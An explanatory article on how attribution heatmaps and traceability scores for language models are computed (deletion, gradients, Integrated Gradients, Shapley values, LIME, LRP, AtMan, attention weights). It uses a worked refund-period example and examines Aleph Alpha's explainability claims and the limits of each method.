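# Heatmaps and traceability scores for language models: what they show about how an output was produced

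## What do heatmaps and traceability scores claim to show?

Heatmaps and traceability scores are ways of showing where a language model's output came from. A heatmap colours the words of the input by how much each one influenced what the model wrote. A traceability score measures how far someone can link an output to a source, and people use "source" for anything from a paragraph in the prompt to a web page in the training data. People use both methods because a large model computes its answers with billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, singles out healthcare, finance and law as the fields where this opacity matters most, because errors there can have serious consequences.

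### How a model gets to "30 days"

Suppose a company gives an assistant two internal documents, a returns policy and a handbook for sales staff, and both state a refund period of 30 days. A customer asks how long she has to return a product, and the assistant correctly answers "30 days". The model might have given the same answer without the documents, because 30 days is a common refund period that probably appeared many times in the training data.

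A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in the prompt (the question, the instructions and any attached documents) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a token with logit z is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the candidates. If the logits for "30", "14" and "60" are 5, 3 and 2, and every other token scores too low to matter, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

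The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, here "days". Often it picks by a weighted random draw, which is one reason the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions* also describes this variation. Most explanations of an output therefore account for the logit or probability of one token at one position, but not for the result of the random draw.

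### From scores to colours

An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to one part of the input, the training data or the model to represent that part's contribution to an output. A heatmap displays the scores for the input as colors over the text.

One way to get the scores is to suppress part of the prompt and measure how the probability of the output changes. Aleph Alpha, an AI company from Heidelberg, sells software that does this with AtMan, a method from the paper *ATMAN* (2023) that raises or lowers the model's attention to chosen parts of the input. In an example from the company's documentation, *Explainability*, the model completes a prompt with "cheese", and the word "French" contributes most. After a small change to the prompt, the completion becomes "pizza". "French" still has the largest effect, but its score is now negative because it made "pizza" less likely, while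 "programmer", "favourite" and "food" made it more likely. A score therefore describes how a piece of input affects a particular output, and the same word can have a different score for another output.

The refund answer shows how easily such scores mislead (the numbers are again invented). With both documents in the prompt, "30" has a probability of 0.84. Suppressing only the returns policy lowers the probability to 0.82, and suppressing only the handbook lowers it to 0.81. Aleph Alpha's function reports the change in the logarithm of the probability, about 0.02 for the policy and 0.04 for the handbook. Both changes are so small that the heatmap stays pale. But suppressing both documents together lowers the probability to 0.45, a change of 0.62 in the logarithm.

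When one document was removed, the other still supplied the answer. Someone who saw only the pale heatmap would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the documents. Even at 0.45, "30" may still be the most likely token because of what the model learned in training.

### Four kinds of link

The term "traceability score" has no standard definition and doesn't refer to a single metric. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 publications, describes traceability as the ability to link source data to generated outputs, where the source data is mostly training data. Aleph Alpha uses the word for links to passages that the model received along with the question. Others use it for the steps inside the model or for a log of what the system did.

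| The output is linked to | Possible result for "30 days" | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt | The policy, the handbook, both or neither, depending on the method | Whether the model would have given the same answer from training |
| Training documents | Web pages of shops with 30-day refunds | Whether the two company documents mattered |
| Steps inside the model | One path that copies "30" from the policy and another that connects "refund" with "30 days" | How much of the computation the diagram leaves out |
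| Logs of the system | The system fetched both documents and passed them to a certain version of the model | Whether the model used either of them |

The gap between the first two rows is technical. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that training data changes the model's weights, while a user's prompt does not. Anyone with access to the model can remove a passage from the prompt and run it again. A training document's effect is harder to remove because it is already spread through the weights, which hold no record of where it came from. The review says current language models cannot trace an output to its original data sources. That is a sweeping claim from a literature search that ended in March 2025, but the lack of a record is a real obstacle.

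Scientific American gives an everyday example of the same gap. Luminous, Aleph Alpha's own family of models, completed "I like to eat my burger with" by adding "fries and salad". AtMan could identify "burger" and "like" as the words that led to this completion, but it could not show why Luminous associated fries with burgers, because that association came from training.

Of the four, only logs involve no estimate of influence. They are also the easiest to produce and come closest to what record-keeping laws require. But the log for the refund question would look the same whether or not the model got "30" from the policy.

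### Influence and support

People often confuse whether a source supports an answer with whether it influenced the answer. A passage supports a statement if it backs the statement up, which anyone can check by reading both, without access to the model. A source influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. Checking this requires experimenting on the model or looking inside it.

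Support and influence can each occur without the other. If the model answered "30 days" purely from training, the returns policy supports the answer but didn't influence it. If the prompt also contained a line about a 30-day free trial, that line might have pushed the model towards "30" without supporting any claim about refunds. In both cases, the answer could carry a citation to the policy, which would be correct because the policy does state 30 days, but the citation wouldn't show the customer how the model arrived at the answer.

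Aleph Alpha (2023) conflated influence with support when it announced that its new function would show which passages in a source "have caused or contradict the answer". A passage that caused the answer must have influenced the model. Contradiction, however, is the opposite of support, and a passage that gives the refund period as 14 days contradicts "30 days" whether or not it had any effect on the model. A negative attribution score does not establish contradiction. For example, "French" lowered the probability of "pizza" without contradicting it.

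### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should distinguish the two. In the refund case, for example, a heatmap that highlights "30 days" in both documents is plausible because it marks exactly what a human reader would have underlined, but it is unfaithful if the model drew on its training instead. A heatmap that highlights a heading and a full stop looks like noise, yet it could accurately show what moved the probability.

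People may judge explanations by how sensible they look, and so reward plausibility. Palikhe and colleagues consider this problem familiar across machine learning, but think the size and architecture of language models make it worse. They warn that in high-stakes uses, a plausible but misleading explanation can undermine safety and accountability. This seems right, and it applies directly to products whose main selling point is a display that a non-specialist can understand at a glance.

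### What Aleph Alpha promised, and what it offers now

Aleph Alpha made its claims early and in plain words. Its April 2023 announcement said that the new Luminous function, now known as Explain, made AI-generated results "traceable and verifiable" and could hold back outputs that had no matching trustworthy source. Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder and then chief executive, said that this transparency would make it possible to use AI for critical tasks in law, healthcare and banking. The company's press page, *Get in touch with our Press Team*, still describes the function as the world's first explainability function for large language models.

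Later in 2023, the company introduced a set of "Control" models, tuned to follow instructions. Hahn reported in *Control AI*, an article for the German technology site heise, that Andrulis called them the only option on the market that offered "explainability, reproducibility and trust". Hahn also reported that no benchmarks were available and that the company would not name its pilot customers. Outsiders could examine the AtMan method because it was public, but they had to rely largely on the company's own statements for the claim that customers could trust the answers.

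Since then the company has changed more than the function has. In August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, a software platform for companies and governments, and advertised "explainability and auditability" among its features. A month later the company turned away from building its own models, according to the European Open Source AI Index, with Andrulis explaining that a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. By October 2026 it again had a new model of its own, Kolibri, and cash.ch's *Aleph Alpha* quotes the company's current chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, on sovereignty and on customers' control over how they use the technology.

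In mid-2026, Aleph Alpha's list of programming interfaces, *The PhariaInference API*, still included Explain as an "/explain" function that returns how much the log-probabilities of a completion would change if the software suppressed individual parts of the prompt. The description is more sober than the 2023 announcement, but Aleph Alpha still promises a better understanding of "the source of a completion". It is unclear how long the function will last. In the June 2026 release notes, *PhariaAI v1.260600.0*, the company deprecated the "luminous worker", the component that runs the Luminous models, without saying whether "/explain" depends on it.

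The owner is changing as well. In September, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced a binding agreement to combine under Cohere's name (*Cohere und Aleph Alpha unterzeichnen Vereinbarung*, 2026). By November the merger was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Explainability is still part of the pitch. A news agency report from late October, Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, describes the deal's aim as combining European research and explainability with global scale.

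### Three claims in one display

Suppliers tend to let a single coloured text carry three separate claims, and Aleph Alpha's documentation contains all of them.

The most modest claim is that the score shows which parts of the input influenced the output, for example that "French" contributed most to "cheese", or that the head of the guitar contributed most to the description of a picture. People can test this claim by changing the input. Björn Deiseroth, one of AtMan's developers, told Scientific American that a bank could use such scores to check whether an algorithm had relied on skin color or gender in judging someone's creditworthiness. A heatmap that wrongly showed little influence from these traits would be dangerous, because it would lead the bank to clear a system that did discriminate.

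A larger claim is that the score shows how the model used the parts of the prompt that influenced its output. Aleph Alpha defines explainability as describing the reasoning behind a model's decisions, and speaks of the "thinking" behind a completion. A list of influential words does not describe that reasoning. Two models could both depend on the "30" in the returns policy, one by copying the number after the words "refund period" and the other by choosing the number that appeared most often in the prompt. Their heatmaps might be identical, but their answers would differ once someone added a document about 14-day deliveries.

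Aleph Alpha also treats the score as a guide to whether to trust the answer. In one of its examples, the model answers from general knowledge and the supplied context contributes nothing. The company takes this as a sign that the answer is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is made up or incorrect. In a second example, the context contributes a lot, and the company concludes that the answer is not a hallucination. Patrick Schramowski, another of AtMan's developers, was more cautious about low scores. He told Scientific American that the content must then have come from the training data, so "you should then check the results thoroughly".

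Schramowski's version is better, because a model can answer correctly from its training or copy faithfully from an outdated policy. The result also depends on how finely the user divides the prompt, which is a setting in Aleph Alpha's software. In the invented numbers above, the refund answer scores 0.02 and 0.04 when the software suppresses one document at a time, so by the company's rule of thumb it looks like a hallucination. When the software suppresses the whole context at once, the same answer scores 0.62 and passes.

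## How is a heatmap of the input computed?

AtMan computes the scores behind a heatmap by suppressing parts of the prompt. Other methods trace the model's arithmetic backwards from the output, or use numbers that the model produces anyway. The methods can give very different scores for the same answer, even when each is applied correctly. A simplified version of the refund example shows why.

Let x1 be 1 when the returns policy is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, and let x2 do the same for the handbook. Suppose the logit for "30" is

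f = 4(x1 + x2 − x1x2)

Without either document, f is 0. With one document it is 4, and with both it is still 4, because the last term cancels the double count. The second document did make a small difference with the earlier numbers.

### Deleting one part at a time

The most direct method is to remove a part of the prompt, run the model again and subtract the new logit from the old one. Removing the returns policy gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 4 − 4 = 0, and removing the handbook also gives 0.

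Deleting one token at a time from a thousand-token prompt takes a thousand extra runs, but the user can reduce this by deleting whole sentences or documents at once. The method works without access to the inside of the model, as long as the provider returns the probabilities of the output.

If a word is simply deleted, the sentence may stop making sense, and the logit may change for that reason rather than because information is missing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes two alternatives. Value Zeroing keeps the token's place but sets its internal representation to zero, while ReAGent uses another language model to replace the word with others that fit. Both take a lot of extra computation.

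### Gradient times input

A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The gradient has one slope for each of these numbers, which measures how much the logit would change if that number changed by a tiny amount. "Gradient times input" multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the results for each token.

Software can compute all the slopes together in a backward pass, which goes through the model's calculations in reverse order. One normal run and one backward pass therefore cover the whole prompt. The backward pass requires access to the entire model and, according to *ATMAN*, almost twice as much memory as a normal run.

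In the refund example, the method lets x1 and x2 take any value from 0 to 1. The slope for x1 is 4(1 − x2). When x1 and x2 are both 1, this slope is 0, so the policy gets a score of 0, and so does the handbook.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard such zeros as a defect. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. They also found that gradients highlighted irrelevant parts of images. In deep models, the slopes can also change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

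### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who worked at Google, proposed averaging the slopes on the way from an "empty" input to the real one. The empty input is the baseline, written x′. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives input i the score

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). For the refund answer, the natural baseline is a prompt with neither document. Both dials then turn up together, and at position α the slope for each is 4(1 − α). It starts at 4 and falls steadily to 0, so the average is 2. Each document gets a score of 2.

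The two scores add up to 4, the difference between the logit with both documents and the logit with neither. This property, called completeness, always holds for Integrated Gradients because the slopes along a path add up to the total change in the logit. Completeness guarantees only the total, so scores of 3 and 1 would also satisfy it.

In practice the software adds up slopes at a limited number of points. With four equally spaced points in the refund example, the slopes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each document gets 1.5 instead of 2. With 20 points each gets 1.9, and the total is 5% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. To limit memory use, Huang and Chan used 16 points for Integrated Gradients when they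 compared methods on the Llama and Mistral models, so their results may understate how well it works.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images because text has no equivalent of a black image, which can reasonably represent "nothing". Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any word. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. That is plausible, but the model never processed an all-zero input during training.

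The scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline already contains the handbook, only the policy's dial moves. Its slope is 0 throughout, so the policy gets 0 instead of 2. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show the same effect with the function x1x2 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods. With an empty baseline, each input gets 1/2, but if x1 is already at 1 in the baseline, x2 gets the whole score. They consider both results valid because each compares the real input with a different baseline.

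### Shapley values and LIME

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint payoff among the members of a group. To apply it to a prompt, one adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes when it is added. If the policy comes first, it adds 4 and the handbook adds 0. If the handbook comes first, it adds 4 and the policy adds 0, so the average for each is 2.

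For d parts, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs through every set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those parts are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before part i in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the whole effect, interchangeable parts must get equal scores, a part that never changes anything must get 0, and if two payoffs are combined, their scores must combine in the same way. The proof takes v as given, so someone still has to decide what the model receives in place of the missing parts.

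The number of runs doubles with each added part. Two documents need four runs and twenty parts need over a million, and Sarpong and Commey say exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond that. Practitioners therefore try a random sample of orders, or use KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values by fitting a linear formula to a sample of incomplete prompts.

LIME also fits a linear formula to incomplete prompts, but it gives the most weight to those closest to the original. The refund example has only four possible prompts. If all four count equally, LIME gives each document a score of 2. If each missing document halves a prompt's weight, each score is 1.33, and if each missing document divides the weight by ten, each score is 0.36. Changing this one setting can therefore move the result from the Shapley value almost to the result of single deletion.

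Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the refund answer because the documents play identical roles. The methods are also closely related in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that Integrated Gradients applies a cost-sharing rule from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method, to machine learning. But the two can disagree, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of an output that equals the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

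### Why both 0 and 2 are correct

Single deletion measures how much the logit would drop if one document were removed. It wouldn't drop, so 0 is correct. Gradient times input measures what would happen if one document's influence became slightly weaker, and again the logit would stay the same. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the 4 points that the documents jointly add to the logit. Since the documents have the same effect, 2 each is also correct.

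None of these results is enough to show how the documents work together. The table compares the refund formula with two other invented formulas. In all three cases, the logit is 0 without the documents and 4 with both.

| How the documents combine | Single deletion and gradient times input | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough: 4(x1 + x2 − x1x2) | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
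| Each adds half: 2x1 + 2x2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Both are necessary: 4x1x2 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

A heatmap with two equally bright documents could come from any of these three models. A company that wanted to withdraw its returns policy would need to know which model it had, because the answer would survive in the top row but lose all its support in the bottom row. Deletion would show the difference here, but its scores add up to 0 in one case and 8 in another, so they can't be read as shares of the total effect of 4.

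Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state the assumptions behind it. For the refund answer, this would mean naming the method, the baseline and what replaced a missing document. Without these details, a reader can't tell what a score of 0 or 2 means.

### Attention weights

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which information passes between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each layer of the model, the token being processed gets a list of numbers called a query, and every token it can draw on gets a key and a value. The model compares the query q with each key k_i and computes the weights

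a_i = softmax(q · k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made heatmap. They also cost nothing extra, because the model has to compute them anyway.

However, a high weight does not always mean a large contribution. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5, while "30" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10. The full stop contributes a vector of length 0.3, and "30" contributes one of length 1.

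Another problem is that a transformer has many sets of attention weights, and someone has to choose which to display or how to combine them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out that attention isn't specific to an output, so the same weights would have to explain both why "30" scored high and why "14" scored low. They add that attention weights leave out the rest of the model, including the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have found stored factual knowledge.

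### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, studied recurrent networks with added attention. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one word at a time. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts one of their main findings, that attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with importance scores from gradients. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights and found very different ones that led to nearly the same prediction. They argued that if several different heatmaps fit the same output, none of them can be treated as its explanation.

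In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained models to classify questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. To test attention, they set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked how the output changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a randomly chosen one. But even when the highest weight was larger than the random one by 0.4, a big gap for weights that add up to 1, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

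In one group of models, which weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted category for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith suspect that this is partly because several sentences each contain enough evidence for the prediction. The two refund documents present the same problem.

They therefore also removed items one after another, from the most to the least important, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but for 10 of the 16 models that used context to interpret words, ranking by gradient needed fewer than ranking by attention in over half the texts. The paper concludes that attention "noisily predicts" importance. That is a poor result on an easy test, which only checked whether the weights showed what mattered to the attention layer itself,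 not how the original words had influenced the whole model.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the parts of the model that compute them, and treated each weight as if it could take any value independently. The trained model might never produce the alternative weights found this way. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

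The refund example supports their argument about exclusivity. If all the attention moved from the policy to the handbook, the answer would still be "30 days". This shows that the model could have used the handbook, but not that it failed to use the policy. Still, the reply is a weak defense of attention heatmaps, because Serrano and Smith's results don't depend on whether an explanation has to be unique.

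Later researchers mostly tried to improve on raw attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions one approach that accounts for the size of the value vectors, which would fix the problem with the full stop. It also cites Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other ways of scoring the input already exist. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites Serrano and Smith's experiments as evidence that attention combined with gradients predicts a word's importance better than attention alone.

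Researchers still disagree about whether attention counts as an "explanation", but they now use it more carefully. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, still treats attention as a partial explanation, and supports this by removing the sentences with the highest attention and checking whether the prediction changes. This seems the right way to use attention, since guessing what mattered takes little compute and the guess is then tested.

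### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit of the output and distributes it backwards through the model. Each neuron, or unit of the network, passes its share to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron's value of 6 came from contributions of 4, 3 and −1, and the neuron has a relevance of 3, its inputs get 2, 1.5 and −0.5. In a common version of the rule, input i gets

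R_i = Σ_j (W_ji x_i / (z_j + ε)) × R_j

where x_i is the input's value, W_ji is the strength of its connection to neuron j, z_j is that neuron's total, R_j is its relevance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what ε and the constants built into the network (called biases) absorb.

Attention makes a heatmap of the input difficult to compute because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. One solution is to treat the attention weights as fixed and pass relevance only through the values, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains. The score then reflects what the model took from a token, but not why it attended to that token. Early versions for transformers also skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

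AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, also sends relevance through the queries, the keys and the softmax. If s_i is the attention weight that the softmax gives to raw score x_i, the raw score gets relevance x_i(R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j). This step doesn't preserve the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They say earlier rules, which preserved the total, could make the calculation unstable. AttnLRP takes about as long as a single backward pass and needs full access to the model.

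LRP's scores for the refund example depend on how the network is built, even among networks that produce the right logit for every combination of documents. One such network could compute 4x1 + 4 max(0, x2 − x1), which takes the policy's signal and adds any amount by which the handbook's is stronger. With both documents present, the rule above gives 4 to the policy and 0 to the handbook. Another could compute 4(x1 + x2) − 4 max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which adds both signals and subtracts the overlap. In that network, the rule gives 0 to both documents and the entire 4 to the constant −1.

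Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input and showed that LRP assigns them different scores, which they consider a flaw. Whether it is one depends on the purpose of the heatmap. If the user wants to know how the output depends on the input, the two networks should get identical scores. But a heatmap meant to show how the model arrived at its answer should also reflect the differences inside the networks.

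### AtMan

AtMan leaves the text of the prompt alone and weakens the attention that the model pays to one token. Before the softmax, it multiplies all the raw attention scores for that token by 1 − s, where s is the strength of the suppression. *ATMAN* sets s to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score, and does this in every layer. The token's attribution score is then

L(with the token suppressed) − L(original)

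where L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the output (averaged if the output has several tokens). In the paper's example, the model continues "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries". The cross-entropy is 1.72 at first, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. It rises most when AtMan suppresses "burgers", to 14.2, which means that the probability falls below one in a million.

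Suppressing a token reduces the attention it gets without deleting it. Suppose two tokens have raw attention scores of 4 and 0, which gives the first token 98% of the attention. Multiplying its score by 0.1 reduces its share only to 60%. The paper argues for this partial suppression and reports that blocking tokens completely gave worse results.

The published formula also has the opposite of its intended effect on negative scores, increasing the attention to a token it is meant to suppress. If two tokens have raw scores of −2 and 0, the first gets 12% of the attention. Applying the formula to that token changes its score to −0.2 and increases its share to 45%.

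If suppression removed a document's influence completely, AtMan would give each refund document 0, just as single deletion does. According to the AtMan paper, suppressing single tokens would often fail when a prompt contains redundant information, so AtMan can suppress similar tokens together. It includes every token whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of the chosen token, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Two copies of "30" should pass this test easily. But if one document has "30 days" and the other "one month", the similarity may be too low.

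AtMan runs the model once for each part of the prompt, but needs hardly more memory than normal use of the model. In one test it took 1 to 3 seconds to score 144 parts of an image, about ten times as long as a gradient-based method. For a model with 34 billion parameters, however, the gradient-based method needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory available. Achtibat and colleagues criticize methods like AtMan for needing too much computing time, while *ATMAN* criticizes gradient-based methods for needing too much memory. Both criticisms are correct, and which matters more depends on the hardware.

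AtMan's heatmaps contain unexplained noise. The Decoder's *AtMan could solve the biggest problem of ChatGPT* quotes the AtMan team as saying that "undesirable artifacts still remain" and that it is unclear whether these come from the method or from the transformer itself.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access | Extra computation for n parts | Scores for the refund documents |
|---|---|---|---|
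| Attention weights | Attention inside the model | Practically none | The formula for f doesn't determine them |
| Gradient times input | Whole model | One backward pass | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole model | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes | 2 and 2 |
| AttnLRP | Whole model | About one backward pass | Depends on how the network is built |
| Single deletion | Output probabilities | n runs | 0 and 0 |
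| Shapley values | Output probabilities | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample | 2 and 2 |
| LIME | Output probabilities | One run per sampled prompt | Between 0 and 2 |
| AtMan | Attention inside the model | n runs | 0 and 0, if suppression is complete |

A company that uses someone else's closed model can compute a heatmap only with deletion, Shapley values or LIME, and only if the provider returns probabilities. Otherwise the provider must compute the heatmap, as Aleph Alpha does for its customers.

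### How the display changes the picture

After a method has produced its scores, the designer of the display can still change what people see. Many displays stretch the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the earlier version of the refund example, suppressing the policy gave a score of 0.02 and suppressing the handbook gave 0.04. After stretching, the policy is blank and the handbook has the strongest colour. Scores of 2 and 4 would produce the same picture, although the effects would be a hundred times larger.

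Negative scores are another source of confusion. In Aleph Alpha's pizza example, "French" has a negative score. A display that replaces negative scores with zero would leave the word blank, and one that ignores the minus sign would colour it as if it had helped. Huang and Chan set negative contributions to zero in their method, Grad-ELLM, so its heatmaps can't show evidence against the output. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they examined a model that grades eye disease. The edges of the damaged areas had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the model was focusing on the edges.

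Colours have no fixed meaning either. Sundararajan and colleagues used red for negative scores in their eye scans and for positive scores in the text examples of the same paper.

Models also split many words into several tokens, so the display has to combine the token scores into one score per word. Suppose "non-refundable" consists of three tokens with scores of −1.2, 1.0 and 0.1. Their sum is −0.1, so the word looks almost irrelevant. If the display uses the score furthest from zero, the word gets −1.2 and looks like strong evidence against the output. Adding the scores at least preserves completeness for methods that have it.

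Some displays mark only the highest scores. To make their examples easier to read, Huang and Chan highlight the top 10% of tokens. This always highlights something, even if every score is close to zero, and it can highlight only part of a phrase. In one of their examples, a negative film review contains the words "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlighted the whole phrase, but other methods tended to highlight isolated words such as "positive", which makes it look as if the model had called the review negative because of the word "positive".

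## What does a heatmap explain when the model writes many words?

Each of these methods explains one number, such as the logit for "30". That suits a classifier, such as a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, because it reads the text once and gives one answer. A language model reads the text again for every token it writes. Suppose it tells the customer, "You can return it within 30 days." Once the model has written "30", that token becomes part of the input for choosing "days", and is probably the strongest clue. A heatmap for "days" could therefore put most of its colour on the model's own sentence and little on the returns policy, even if the policy was the reason the model wrote "30".

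### Five choices behind a heatmap

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states which question they answer. The "contract" consists of five choices that specify that question.

| Choice | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| The score to explain | The logit of "30", its probability or the logarithm of its probability |
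| What stays fixed | For instance, the words "You can return it within" |
| The output | "30" alone, or the whole sentence |
| The generation process | One token after another (diffusion language models instead refine a whole text over many rounds) |
| The parts eligible for a score | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the model's earlier words |

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If both the prompt and the model's earlier words can receive a score, Integrated Gradients gives most of the score for "noir" to "Le chien est". That is a reasonable account of how the model predicted the next word, but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from expects the answer "black". With the same model, prompt, translation and method, "black" gets the highest score when "Le chien est" is held fixed and only the prompt can receive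 a score.

The model still reads the fixed words, but their dials in the refund formula stay fully turned up from the start, so they get a score of exactly 0. The remaining scores add up to what the prompt contributed given those words.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt didn't matter because most of the colour falls on the model's own words. Suppose a model summarizes a report and invents a fact. A heatmap for the invented word highlights the words just before it and leaves the report pale, so the developer decides that the model invented the fact based on its own earlier words, and changes how the model picks words. The cause may have been a misleading passage in the report, which a heatmap restricted to the report could have revealed.

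But holding the earlier words fixed can also hide a source's influence. If the model writes "The refund period is 30 days, so you have 30 days", it may have copied the second "30" from the first. With the first "30" fixed, the policy could get a score near 0 for the second, even though the model may have originally taken the number from the policy.

### How much the choices change

To measure the effect, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, with 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of questions and answers. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. On average, 29% of the attribution (ignoring sign) fell on the model's own earlier tokens, 25% on the question and 10% on the system prompt, which contains the general instructions. The other 36% fell on template tokens, which separate the parts of a conversation. Much of that was on the marker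 at the start, which attracts attention but carries no content. The question and the instructions, which most people would think of as the prompt, therefore received only about a third of the attribution.

Nguyen then held the model's earlier tokens fixed and ranked the prompt tokens again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, just over half of the five highest-scored prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

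The choice of score mattered about as much. The rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.57. They can differ because the log-probability also depends on the other candidates. Suppose the logits are still 5 for "30", 3 for "14" and 2 for "60", but the prompt now contains only the returns policy. The words "how long" in the question raise all three logits by 3, while the policy raises only the logit for "30", by 2. With single deletion, a heatmap of the logit gives "how long" a 3 and the policy a 2. A heatmap of the log-probability gives "how long" a 0, because raising all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities, and gives the policy 0.69.

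Even the probability and the log-probability led to different rankings, with a correlation of only 0.47. At any single point, their gradients differ only by a common factor, the probability itself, so they rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many points, and this factor changes from point to point. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of score visible to the user by offering separate heatmaps for a particular logit, the whole set of probabilities and the model's certainty.

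The 29% comes from short answers and a single attribution method, so it is not a fixed property of language models. In an answer of several paragraphs, the model would have far more of its own text to draw on. Nguyen works for Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models and may benefit if people lose faith in heatmaps for ordinary models, although the paper presents its views as Nguyen's own. The model and the questions are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

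### Why the scores may not add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that a layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest router scores. This routing can interfere with completeness, a property that Integrated Gradients should satisfy. As the input moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the router may suddenly switch to a different expert, which makes the output jump.

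Suppose the logit rises steadily by 0.5, jumps by 2 when the router switches, and then rises by another 0.5. The total change is 3, but the slopes before and after the jump account for only 1. Taking more points along the path doesn't recover the missing 2, because no slope contains the jump.

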